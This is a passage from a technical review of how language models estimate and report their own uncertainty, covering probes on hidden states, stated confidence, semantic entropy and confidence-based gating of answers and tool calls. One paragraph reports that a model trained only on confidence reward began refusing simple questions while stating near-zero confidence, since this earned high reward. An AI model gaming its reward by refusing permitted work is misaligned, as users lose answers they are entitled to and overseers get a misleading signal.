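Kang and colleagues compared many methods on the same language model, Llama 3 8B. The table shows AUROCs for five of them. Two ask the model to rate its own answer. For stated confidence, the model writes a number from 0 to 100. For P(True), it judges whether its answer is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True". The other three are semantic entropy and two trained detectors, SAPLMA and LARS. SAPLMA is the hidden-state head by Azaria and Mitchell. LARS is a separate small transformer that reads the question, the answer and the token probabilities, but no hidden states.

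| Method | Trivia | School mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 |

The head clearly beat sampling several answers and asking the model on short answers, but it came last on biographies, which contain many separate facts. LARS did slightly better than the head on all three tests. Much of the head's advantage therefore seems to come from labelled training examples, as Kang and colleagues suggest, rather than from access to the hidden states.

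AUROC scores depend heavily on the set-up. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, also tested semantic entropy on trivia answers by an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They measured an AUROC of 0.600, while Kang and colleagues measured 0.799. That gap is larger than any difference between methods in the trivia column, so small differences between studies mean very little.

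### Errors that a model repeats

If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" every time, its semantic entropy is zero and it looks certain. Drawing more samples doesn't help, and a semantic entropy probe has the same problem. A head trained on right-or-wrong labels could in principle do better, since its labels mark such answers as wrong.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers kept whole topics, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, for testing.

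Yax and colleagues trained a linear head that read the hidden state at the end of the network and produced a number between 0 and 1, rather than having the model generate text. They trained the head together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the network's weights, so the hidden states could change during training too. The head had to predict the accuracy of answers from the original model, which had no adapters.

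Before training, the models wrote their confidence as text, and it had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). The trained heads had an average correlation of 0.73 on the test topics. These measurements differ in both training and readout, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. A head on the frozen models would have shown how much the adapters contributed.

The main result concerns what the trained confidence followed. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They defined consistency from the entropy $H$ of the probabilities over all $M$ options:

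$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't, but its consistency is 0.88 either way. A head that detects repeated errors should follow accuracy rather than consistency in such cases.

On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was often close to zero. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99 versus 0.84 for consistency). The arithmetic test questions were easy multiplications, and the training set included easy additions and harder multiplications, so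 the "new" topic was very close to familiar ones.

This held across the ten models. When heads were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and academic ones. The further an individual question was from the training data, the more confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy.

Consistency is a useful general cue because a competent model is usually right when it strongly prefers one answer. To find the exceptions, a head must learn where this particular model goes wrong, and that knowledge may not carry over to other subjects. Training on the medical and academic questions fits this account, since the heads followed consistency early on and only later learned the accuracy of individual training questions. The account would also explain why semantic entropy probes generalised better than probes trained on correctness.

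Yax and colleagues computed consistency from the output probabilities, without sampling, so on unfamiliar topics their heads were largely estimating something the model's output already provides. This fits the small gains Carmichael found after controlling for output confidence. Yax and colleagues reject the explanation that the signal leaks from the final layer, because heads in the middle of the network also followed consistency. Those heads had a lower average correlation with accuracy (0.55), and on arithmetic they mostly no longer followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

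The heads may still detect some repeated errors on distant topics. The study compares two correlations but doesn't hold consistency fixed, so it can't rule out that the heads also carry a smaller signal about accuracy. It also covers only fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning.

### Asking during reasoning

Asking a model to rate its reasoning while writing it seems to fail badly. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, had four models solve mathematics problems and, after every step, give one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, then located the first error in each of 2,017 faulty solutions. In a separate test on 100 solutions with known errors, the judge had found the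 exact step in 85.

At the first error, the average confidence that everything was still correct ranged from 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% for Phi-4. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama 3.1's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also dropped that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

Theron labeled every step after the first error as wrong, so later steps were more likely to be labeled wrong. The step number alone predicted these labels with an AUROC of about 0.7. Comparing only steps at the same position removed this effect, and stated confidence then had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561, little or no better than guessing.

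The models did respond when Theron changed the percentages. He cut solutions off after their first error, replaced both numbers with either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. He did the same with solutions that were correct so far. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

| Model | After an error, 95% | After an error, 10% | After correct steps, 95% | After correct steps, 10% |
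|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low number helped every model recover from errors but also made each abandon some correct reasoning. Llama gained 10.2 points when the number followed an error and lost 13.0 when it followed correct steps. An outside detector that inserted low numbers would therefore help Llama only if at least 56% of its insertions followed actual errors. The Phi-4 figures come from only 25 problems, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

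Theron offers three possible explanations for the models' failure to notice errors. First, writing a step may commit the model to it, making text that affirms the step more likely. Second, the models may be unable to check such reasoning at all. Phi-4, which is about twice the size of the others and better at mathematics, did no better at noticing errors, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation. Third, the models may register uncertainty internally but fail to turn it into a percentage.

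The study does not settle the question. Theron suggests showing each model its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt to test whether commitment is the problem. Comparing the stated numbers with the token probabilities at the error would test whether the format is the problem. The heads that Ni and colleagues trained on reasoning steps detected wrong steps far better than chance, which gives some support to the format explanation. But those heads read a different model and may have relied on cues in the text.

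Another way to test the format is to read the model's rating from its inner layers. Xiao and colleagues asked models to rate a finished answer from 0 to 9. They applied the output layer to hidden states from several late layers, averaged the logits and took the average rating under the resulting probabilities. If half the probability is on 5 and half on 9, the score is 7. The method needed no training, and across four models it raised the average AUROC by 1 to 7 points over the best of the alternatives tested, which included semantic entropy and P(True). Because the models rated only finished answers, the experiment doesn't show whether the method would reveal errors during reasoning.

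The four models in Theron's study are small and fairly old. None is a reasoning model trained to check and revise its own work, so newer systems may detect more of their errors.

### Training the model to state its confidence

Training can make stated confidence much more useful. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained models to write a confidence score before each answer. During training, a model attempts the same question several times, and the share of correct attempts, $\hat{p}$, becomes the target for its stated confidence $s$. The reward for the confidence score is

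$$r = -(s - \hat{p})^2$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the target confidence is 0.25. Stating 0.9 gives a reward of −0.42, while stating 0.3 gives almost zero. A separate reward for correctness applies only to the answer tokens.

Li and colleagues trained the models on mathematics alone and then tested them on other subjects as well. They also trained a small head to predict success from frozen hidden states before the answer. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

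| Method | Mathematics | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of the original model | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Head on frozen hidden states | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Trained stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The head was clearly better on mathematics but had no advantage on the other subjects. On two smaller Qwen models, training the model to state its confidence worked better than the head on all three subjects. The comparison isn't exact, because the head read a version of the model trained only to answer correctly.

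Stating the score took about ten tokens. In a separate comparison, voting among several sampled answers used about 9,500 tokens per mathematics question and reached an AUROC of 0.80, while the score the model was trained to state reached 0.73. On code, the stated score did better, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.69 for voting.

Training the model itself can also affect its answers. The 7B model got 47.9% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 50.2% for the version trained only on correctness. Worse, when Li and colleagues trained for correctness first and then for confidence alone, the model began to refuse simple questions while stating a confidence close to zero. A refusal counts as wrong, so the low confidence was accurate and earned a high reward. Training a head on a frozen network avoids this problem because the model's answers don't change.

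### Choosing a method

If a model returns only text, the practical options are sampling several answers or asking the model. A head is usually better if the activations are available and there are enough labelled questions from the intended field. On new subjects, it is worth checking the head against sampling before relying on it.

| Method | Cost in use | Access needed | Labels needed | Typical failure |
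|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Almost none | Token probabilities | None | High confidence in a wrong answer |
| Sampling | Five to ten times one answer, plus grouping | Text | None | Repeated errors look certain |
| Asking | A few tokens or a short extra prompt | Text | None, unless the model is trained for it | Nearly every rating is high |
| Head | Usually small | Internal activations | Right-or-wrong labels, or sampled answers for semantic entropy | Less reliable on unfamiliar material |

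## What do heads reveal about a network's internal states?

A successful head shows that a network's activations contain information about likely errors, but not that the network uses it. The best evidence of use comes from experiments that change the activations, which suggest that a kind of confidence affects whether language models answer a question. But this confidence seems to be closely tied to the output probabilities and to add little information about which answers are right.

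### Readable or used?

Suppose a tiny network has two entries in its hidden state, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and computes its output as

$$y = 3z_1 + 0 \cdot z_2$$

If $z_2$ happens to be high whenever the network is wrong, a head that reads $z_2$ will predict errors very well. But the network doesn't use this information, since setting $z_2$ to any other number would leave the output unchanged.

Before asking about use, researchers need to check that the head's score reflects something the network learned. One control is to shuffle the right-or-wrong labels and retrain the head, which should then do no better than chance on new questions. If it does better, the procedure is producing the score. For example, someone who tries 32 layers and reports only the best one will usually get an AUROC above 0.5 by luck. Carmichael's probes passed a test of this kind.

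Another control is to train the head on a copy of the network with random weights. This copy has learned nothing, but its hidden states still depend on the words in the question, and the head may learn which words tend to appear in hard questions. If the head has an AUROC of 0.70 on the untrained copy and 0.80 on the trained network, most of its success doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

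Neither control can show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. But a large change to the activations may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so an effect only shows that those activations can influence the output. Switching off a component that the network normally uses may also have no effect, because other components compensate.

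### Where the signal is

The uncertainty signal tends to be strongest in a network's middle layers. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a frozen language model was about to answer correctly. They trained a separate probe for each layer on each of 16 question sets, covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and programming. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the probes at layer 17 were the most accurate on average. In the other models, the best layers were usually between halfway and three quarters of the way through. The probes did about equally well on Llama models with three and eight billion parameters.

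Each linear probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states. Most of these directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, whereas they should have been similar if all the probes had detected the same uncertainty signal. A probe trained on one set of questions also often performed near chance on another. Probes transferred well mainly among the three sets of mathematical word problems and among some of the factual sets. Cohen and colleagues conclude that language models learn several separate types of uncertainty.

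The angles are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose two probes each learned the same useful direction, with a length of 1, plus random noise with a length of 3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two noise parts will be almost at right angles to each other and to the useful direction. The cosine of the angle between the probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles, is then about

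$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3^2}\,\sqrt{1+3^2}} = 0.1$$

The probes look almost unrelated even though both detect the same thing.

The poor transfer is better evidence, but the study measured it by accuracy, which depends on a cut-off. If every score on a new set of questions is higher by the same amount, a probe may label every answer as incorrect and still rank the answers perfectly. AUROC would show whether the probe still ranked them well. Gnosis and ReProbe transferred fairly well on ranking measures, although they are larger heads trained on more data.

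Cohen and colleagues also tested whether training a model to express uncertainty makes its errors easier to predict. One Mistral model had learned to use an extra token that stands for "I don't know". Two others, from the Llama and Qwen families, had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The paper reports that both kinds of training helped, but its own table gives a less clear picture. Taking the best layer for each set of questions and averaging the probes' accuracy over all 16 sets gives these figures:

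| Model and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, "I don't know" token | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 0.687 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction tuning | 0.723 | 0.720 |

Only Llama clearly improved. The paper's claim is based on plots that average the results for all the question sets at each layer. A tuned model could look better in those plots if the best layers for each question set were closer together, even if no individual probe became more accurate.

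### Missing knowledge or an open question?

Training a head to predict errors does not train it to distinguish uncertainty about a coin toss from uncertainty about an unfamiliar Swahili word. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by using labels from a larger model.

Their example is the Swedish lake Vänern. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be uncertain about the next token in both. A larger model with more training will probably predict the first correctly, but more training won't remove the uncertainty in the second. So the small model's uncertainty is probably epistemic if the larger model is confident, and probably aleatoric if the larger model is uncertain too.

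In one test, a linear probe read the hidden state of LLaMA 7B and predicted whether the entropy of a larger model, LLaMA 65B, was close to zero or between 2 and 3 bits. The researchers used only tokens on which the 7B model's own entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. The probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the 7B model's entropy, which did badly partly because it could vary so little within the selected range. The researchers also balanced the two groups by the preceding token, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning that, for example, almost anything can follow a full stop.

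The probe was trained on Wikipedia articles, but it also worked on computer code (0.79), European Parliament proceedings (0.81) and question-and-answer forums (0.88). However, this version of the task left out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately sure. Including them lowered the probe's accuracy from the high 80s to about 75%.

The larger model is an imperfect proxy for the truth. If neither model has learned an obscure fact, the method will label the small model's uncertainty as aleatoric. The larger model can also assign high probability to a wrong answer.

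It is also unclear how much the probe detects about the small model's knowledge. A sentence ending in "was born in" has one right answer, whoever reads it. Since the researchers had already selected tokens on which the small model was unsure, the probe only had to recognise text of this kind. It would then be detecting something about the question more than about the model, though a system could still combine it with the model's entropy to find cases where the model lacks an answer that exists.

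Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no probe. They put one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt, as if it came from another document, and asked for the same prediction again. They expected the model to adopt the guess if it lacked knowledge, and to ignore it if the text allowed several continuations. With labels from LLaMA 65B, the method reached an AUROC of 0.68 on LLaMA 7B, against 0.56 for entropy. This is some evidence that the kind of uncertainty affects what the model does next. On Pythia models, however, the method did no better than entropy.

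### When uncertainty appears in a long answer

*U-Space* (October 2026) tracks uncertainty token by token as a model writes. It distinguishes ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. For each category $c$, the method averages the directions linked to words for uncertainty, subtracts the average for words expressing certainty and rescales the result to a length of 1:

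$$\mathbf{b}_c = \mathrm{norm}\bigl(\boldsymbol{\mu}_c^{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_c^{-}\bigr)$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups of words have in common. The method then adjusts the four directions so that they are at right angles to each other, and measures how far each token's hidden state points along each one. It requires no training on right or wrong answers.

In one example, a Qwen model answers whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The head's reading is mostly "missing information" while the model writes that Shakespeare never specified Hamlet's handedness, and mostly "conflicting evidence" when the model discusses his love for Ophelia and his cruelty towards her. The readings are shares that add up to one, so they show which category is largest but not how much uncertainty there is.

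The study also tested a single score for the whole answer, calculated by multiplying a reading taken at the end of the reasoning by the average entropy of the tokens. This score had an AUROC of 0.71 for detecting wrong answers, but the number of tokens alone did almost as well, at 0.69. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC for length dropped to 0.52, while the AUROC for the combined score only dropped to 0.69. Average entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.66 in that comparison, so the reading from the uncertainty directions added about 0.03.

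This score uses only one reading at the end, so it can't show whether the token-by-token map finds where an answer goes wrong. A better test would compare the map with solutions in which someone has marked the first error, as in Theron's study of stated confidence.

The researchers also added the uncertainty directions to the hidden states while the models were running, which made them hesitate and lose confidence, even on simple questions. The paper treats this as causal evidence that the directions shape behaviour. But the directions come from words for doubt, so adding them should almost automatically make doubtful language more likely. Removing them when a model is already hesitating would better test whether it relies on them.

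### How a signal can form without a head

Ordinary next-token training alone can produce an uncertainty signal. One appeared within 600 training steps in a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 11 layers and 768 entries in each hidden state.

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token according to its overall frequency in text. In this model, entry 275 of the hidden state came to produce that fallback. When the entry is strongly negative and outweighs the others, the output is close to the overall token frequencies. A feed-forward unit that detects a specific fact can raise the entry, which moves the output away from those frequencies, while a unit that responds to ambiguous text can lower it.

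A toy model helps explain why one entry takes on this job. The toy predicts the next digit from the previous one, without any layers in between. Each previous digit $j$ has a number $x_{j,d}$ for every entry $d$, each possible next digit $k$ has a number $o_{k,d}$, and the logit for $k$ is

$$s_{jk} = \sum_d x_{j,d}\,o_{k,d}$$

Suppose the digit 4 is common and training needs to raise its logit after every previous digit. The correction to $o_{4,d}$ depends on the sum of the values $x_{j,d}$. If four previous digits have values of 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 in one entry and all have a value of 10 in another, the corrections cancel in the first entry and add up to 40 times the amount for a single value of 1 in the second. The second entry therefore learns the overall frequencies much faster. In the toy experiment, random starting values spread these frequencies over both entries, but when the first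 entry started at 10 for every digit, it learned nearly all of them.

The larger model had no such entry at the start, but it had a small imbalance in entry 275. The token for "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, and by chance its starting value in that entry was an extreme −3.7. The first training step gave tokens that often follow "the" a negative output weight for the entry, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive logit. Many of these tokens are common in all kinds of text, so in the second step the feed-forward networks began to lower the entry everywhere, and 98% of the hidden states became more negative there. Nearly all inputs now had the same sign in entry 275, as in the toy model, so each further step strengthened the pattern.

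Two other entries developed related fallbacks, one for the start of a document and the other for the middle of a word. A hidden state made up mostly of these three entries reproduced the overall token frequencies with a loss of 7.73, compared with a best possible loss of 7.66 and a loss of 10.8 for a uniform guess.

This is one informal experiment on a small model early in training. The model also had no output bias (a fixed number added to each token's logit), which could have stored the frequencies instead. Still, the experiment plausibly shows how next-token prediction alone can produce a readable signal. The network uses entry 275, since the output layer reads it directly. But this also means the signal appears in the output probabilities, so a head that detected only this entry would add little information beyond output confidence.

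### Does confidence come from the answering process?

If a head reads something like confidence, the network may compute it separately or as part of finding the answer. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a P(IK) probe, which read the last layer of a frozen language model and estimated the chance that the model would answer correctly.

Causal tracing runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second replaces the vectors for key words, such as a person's name, with zeros, which removes the information about whom the question concerns. The third repeats the second but restores the hidden state from the first run at one layer and token. If the correct answer becomes likely again, that location matters for producing the answer.

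The researchers compared the probability of the correct answer, $m$, with the probe's output, $p$. If both depend on the same parts of the network, restoring one location should bring them back by the same proportion:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

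Suppose zeroing the name lowers $m$ from 0.8 to 0.1 and $p$ from 0.7 to 0.3. If restoring one location raises $m$ halfway back, to 0.45, $p$ should also rise halfway back, to 0.5.

They also switched off attention and feed-forward layers by replacing their outputs with zeros. Across eight models and five datasets, mostly of factual questions, the answers and the probe largely responded to the same changes. One of the exceptions was the question of who owns Google Street View, where restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, "Google".

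Teplica and colleagues conclude that confidence comes mainly from the process that finds the answer. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model then uses the confidence. A probe that only copied output confidence would also change whenever the answer did. The causal tracing analysis also left out questions on which the model was confidently wrong, where a separate error signal would be most valuable, because there was no correct answer to restore.

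### Do models act on their confidence?

Stronger evidence that models use their confidence comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked four language models factual questions with four answer options and recorded each model's confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option that let the models abstain.

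Earlier confidence predicted whether a model later abstained. For GPT-4o, a 0.1 increase in confidence, computed from rescaled output probabilities, lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, so the model was not simply avoiding questions that are usually hard.

That is still only a correlation, so the researchers intervened on Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They averaged the hidden states from 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a confidence direction. They then added this direction to the hidden state, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards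 high confidence.

When pushed most strongly towards low confidence, the model was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 53.7% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. The extra abstentions under the low-confidence push therefore removed wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones.

The researchers' definition of confidence is a problem because they chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The direction may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain. If it does, we should expect adding it to change how often the model abstains. A direction taken from questions without an abstention option would avoid this problem.

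The same problem affects their analysis of how the change worked. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But the model always chose the option with the highest probability, so the gap in probability between the best answer and abstaining determined whether it abstained. A measure of how far that gap moved will therefore account for much of the effect.

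In another experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence still predicted its choices at each threshold. This supports the claim that the models use confidence when they abstain, without relying on the steering direction. However, Gemma largely did not follow the original instruction, so the researchers had to reword the prompt. Together, the experiments are good evidence for the claim, though the steering result alone is open to doubt.

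In the same study, linear probes on Gemma's hidden state just before it answered explained up to 58% of the variation in its output-based confidence and 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated in words. Using the same hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for output confidence. Any further information about correctness in those states barely helped predict whether Gemma would abstain, with an AUROC of 0.51.

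Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for output confidence, although it was worse than output confidence at identifying right answers. So the models' choices about whether to answer seem to depend on more than the output probabilities, but a model can act on its confidence even when that confidence is inaccurate.

### Does a self-report depend on the state it describes?

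When a model outputs a confidence of 70%, it may only have learned that about 70% is usually appropriate for questions on that subject, rather than be reporting an internal state. The number could still be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model can monitor itself.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied this problem with signals simpler than uncertainty because they could set the true values exactly. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B so that an added head could report the activation of a chosen unit in one of the model's feed-forward networks. After training, they replaced the activation with a new number during a run and checked whether the report changed to match.

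After ordinary fine-tuning, a model's reports on its activations often didn't follow changes to those activations. The reports matched the natural activations well, but when researchers replaced the activations of later-layer units at earlier tokens, the reports had almost no relation to the substituted values. The model had learned to guess the activation from other information in the text, which the researchers call causal bypass. Reports on early layers were better, and their correlation with the substituted values reached 0.86.

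They reduced the problem by replacing activations during training as well. The new loss combined the error on natural values, the error on replaced values and a penalty for changing the model's normal predictions:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,L_{\text{drift}}$$

The first two terms complement each other because a model that reports only natural values correctly may be guessing from the text, while one that reports only replaced values correctly may just be detecting that something is abnormal. With both terms, reports followed the replaced values much better, especially in the middle layers, and stayed about as accurate on natural ones. The advantage on natural values was largest on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali web pages, where guesses based on English text were less reliable.

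The same test would be useful for self-modelling networks, which also learn to predict their own activations. It would be harder to apply to uncertainty, because researchers don't know exactly which activations represent it or what the network should report after those activations are changed. The ability to report also did not transfer to units or layers absent from training. If a model has several separate uncertainty signals, as Cohen and colleagues argue, teaching it to report one may not help it report the others.

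## How can a system act on its own uncertainty head?

A system can compare the head's score with a threshold to decide what to do, for example whether to release an answer or send it to a person. This works well on material that resembles the head's training data, but the threshold often needs resetting for new material. A low score also does not identify the right answer.

### Setting the threshold

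Suppose a wrong answer costs 50 and a human check costs 5. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, releasing it unchecked has an expected loss of $50(1-p)$. Checking it costs 5 either way, assuming the checker corrects every error. Releasing is therefore cheaper when

$$50(1-p) < 5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.9$$

The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of an error, so it rises as checks get cheaper. If checkers miss a fifth of the errors, a check prevents a loss of only $40(1-p)$, and the threshold drops to 0.875.

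The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated. Suppose a head scores a group of answers at 0.95 but only 85% of them are right. The system calculates an expected loss of 2.5 per answer and releases them, but the actual loss averages 7.5, which is more than the check would have cost. Scores that are too low also waste money. If the head gives 0.85 to answers that are right 95% of the time, the system pays 5 per check to avoid an average loss of 2.5.

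### Releasing or holding answers

Alves and Vermeersch tested their Gemma head as a gate on 10,705 answers, of which 81% were right. They set a minimum average accuracy for the released answers and measured how many the head could release. They didn't assign costs, so the cost columns below apply the costs of 50 and 5 to their results.

| Accuracy target | Released, head | Released, token probability | Cost per answer, head | Cost per answer, token probability |
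|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 71.8% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 62.1% | 15.4% | 3.45 | 4.62 |
| 97% | 38.2% | 8.4% | 3.66 | 4.71 |

Releasing everything would cost 9.50 per answer, and checking everything would cost 5. The head's AUROC was only slightly higher than that of token probability (0.88 against 0.80), but at the 95% target it released four times as many answers. A strict target depends only on the highest-scored answers, and too many of the answers with the highest token probability were wrong.

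The gate saves nothing in the 90% row because the target is an average, and the answers near the threshold are much worse than average. Lowering the target from 95% to 90% releases another 23.4% of the answers, but only about 77% of those are right. That is well below the 0.9 that the cost rule requires, and the errors cancel all the savings from the better answers. When the costs are known, it is better to apply the threshold to each answer's calibrated probability than to aim for an average.

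The head's raw scores also show why calibration comes first. They were too low, so a threshold of only 0.53 was enough to make the released answers 95% accurate. A threshold of 0.9 would probably have sent many good answers to review.

The result held up in two further tests. Alves and Vermeersch refitted the head with 100 random seeds, and its AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88. They also chose the thresholds on nine tenths of the answers and tested them on the rest. The released answers there still met every target, though this doesn't guarantee that future answers will.

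The best classifier that read only the passage, question and answer as text released 22.7% at the 95% target. Access to the hidden states seems to matter here, but the text classifiers were simple ones on top of a fixed sentence encoder. A fine-tuned language model might have closed some of the gap.

The gate did much worse on six other question sets, even though these also came with passages. Gemma answered only 65% of the questions correctly. The head still ranked the answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82 against 0.73 for token probability. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%. At the costs above, the gate would cost about 5.5 per answer, which is more than checking every answer. Resetting the threshold on labelled answers from the new sets restored 95% accuracy, but the gate could then release only 20.7% of the answers.

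### Deciding whether to run a tool

Language models increasingly act through tools such as a calendar or a command line, where some mistakes are hard to undo. A model asked to delete one file might write a command that erases the whole disk. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) built a detector that decides whether to run each tool call a model writes.

Their threshold is a more general version of the cost rule. It uses the value of running a correct call ($a$), running a wrong one ($b$), holding back a wrong one ($c$) and holding back a correct one ($d$):

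$$\tau = \frac{c-b}{(a-d)+(c-b)}$$

The system runs the call if its estimated probability of being correct is above $\tau$. In the example with human checks, $a$ is 0, $b$ is −50, and $c$ and $d$ are both −5, so $\tau$ is 45/50, or 0.9 again. In the researchers' experiments, a correct call has a value of 1 and a held-back call has a value of 0. A wrong call has a value of −9 in their high-risk setting, so the threshold is also 0.9.

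The detector, called MICE, checks how early the model reached its answer. It applies the model's output layer to the hidden states at every earlier layer to get a rough draft of the tool call from each. A second, smaller language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call. A simple classifier combines these similarities with the probability the model gave the call.

Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on 750 requests involving 50 tools. The table gives the average value per request in the high-risk setting. "Recalibrated probability" means the model's own probability, corrected using the same training examples that MICE used.

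| Model | Raw probability | Recalibrated probability | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.323 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.579 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.528 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

Acting on the raw probability was far worse than never using a tool, which would score zero. Recalibration removed the losses, but only by making the system withhold almost every tool call. MICE identified a few calls safe enough to run, though its gain on the smallest model was not statistically significant.

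Those gains are tiny compared with the maximum possible. The low-risk scores imply that Llama 3 8B wrote a correct call about 40% of the time, so a perfect detector would have scored about 0.4. Most of the benefit in the high-risk setting came from calibration, which needs no internal activations. In the medium-risk setting, where a wrong call loses as many points as a correct one gains, MICE scored between 0.07 and 0.10 on the three models, significantly better than recalibration on each.

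Even this advantage depends on having trained on the tools being tested. When the researchers trained MICE on 49 tools and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every tool, it did no better than recalibrated probability. That baseline had seen all 50 tools in training, so the comparison slightly disadvantages MICE. The paper describes this result as generalising to new tools, which is accurate only in the sense that the detector kept some use on tools it hadn't seen.

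### Stopping a robot or asking for help

A robot can start to fail partway through a task, so a detector has to catch the failure in time. *SAFE* (2025) describes a head for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. At every step, a small network reads the model's last hidden layer and updates a failure score. Its training labels record only whether each whole attempt succeeded, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

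The two versions of the head had average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on simulated tasks they had not trained on. The best alternative, which measured how close the hidden state was to those from earlier failures and successes, reached 0.74. Uncertainty in the model's output tokens did much worse, at 0.62 or less. The head took under a millisecond per step, whereas sampling ten actions to check whether they agreed slowed the robot models by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

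*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which derives error limits from past examples. It uses the scores of successful attempts to set an upper limit for each moment of the task. With a setting of 5%, at most 5% of new successful attempts should cross the limit at any point.

This limits false alarms but not missed failures, and it doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts fail, and the head catches 60 of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 900 successes. That adds 45 alarms, so only 57% of all alarms are real. The limit also holds only if new attempts resemble the ones used to set it, but the researchers set it on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones.

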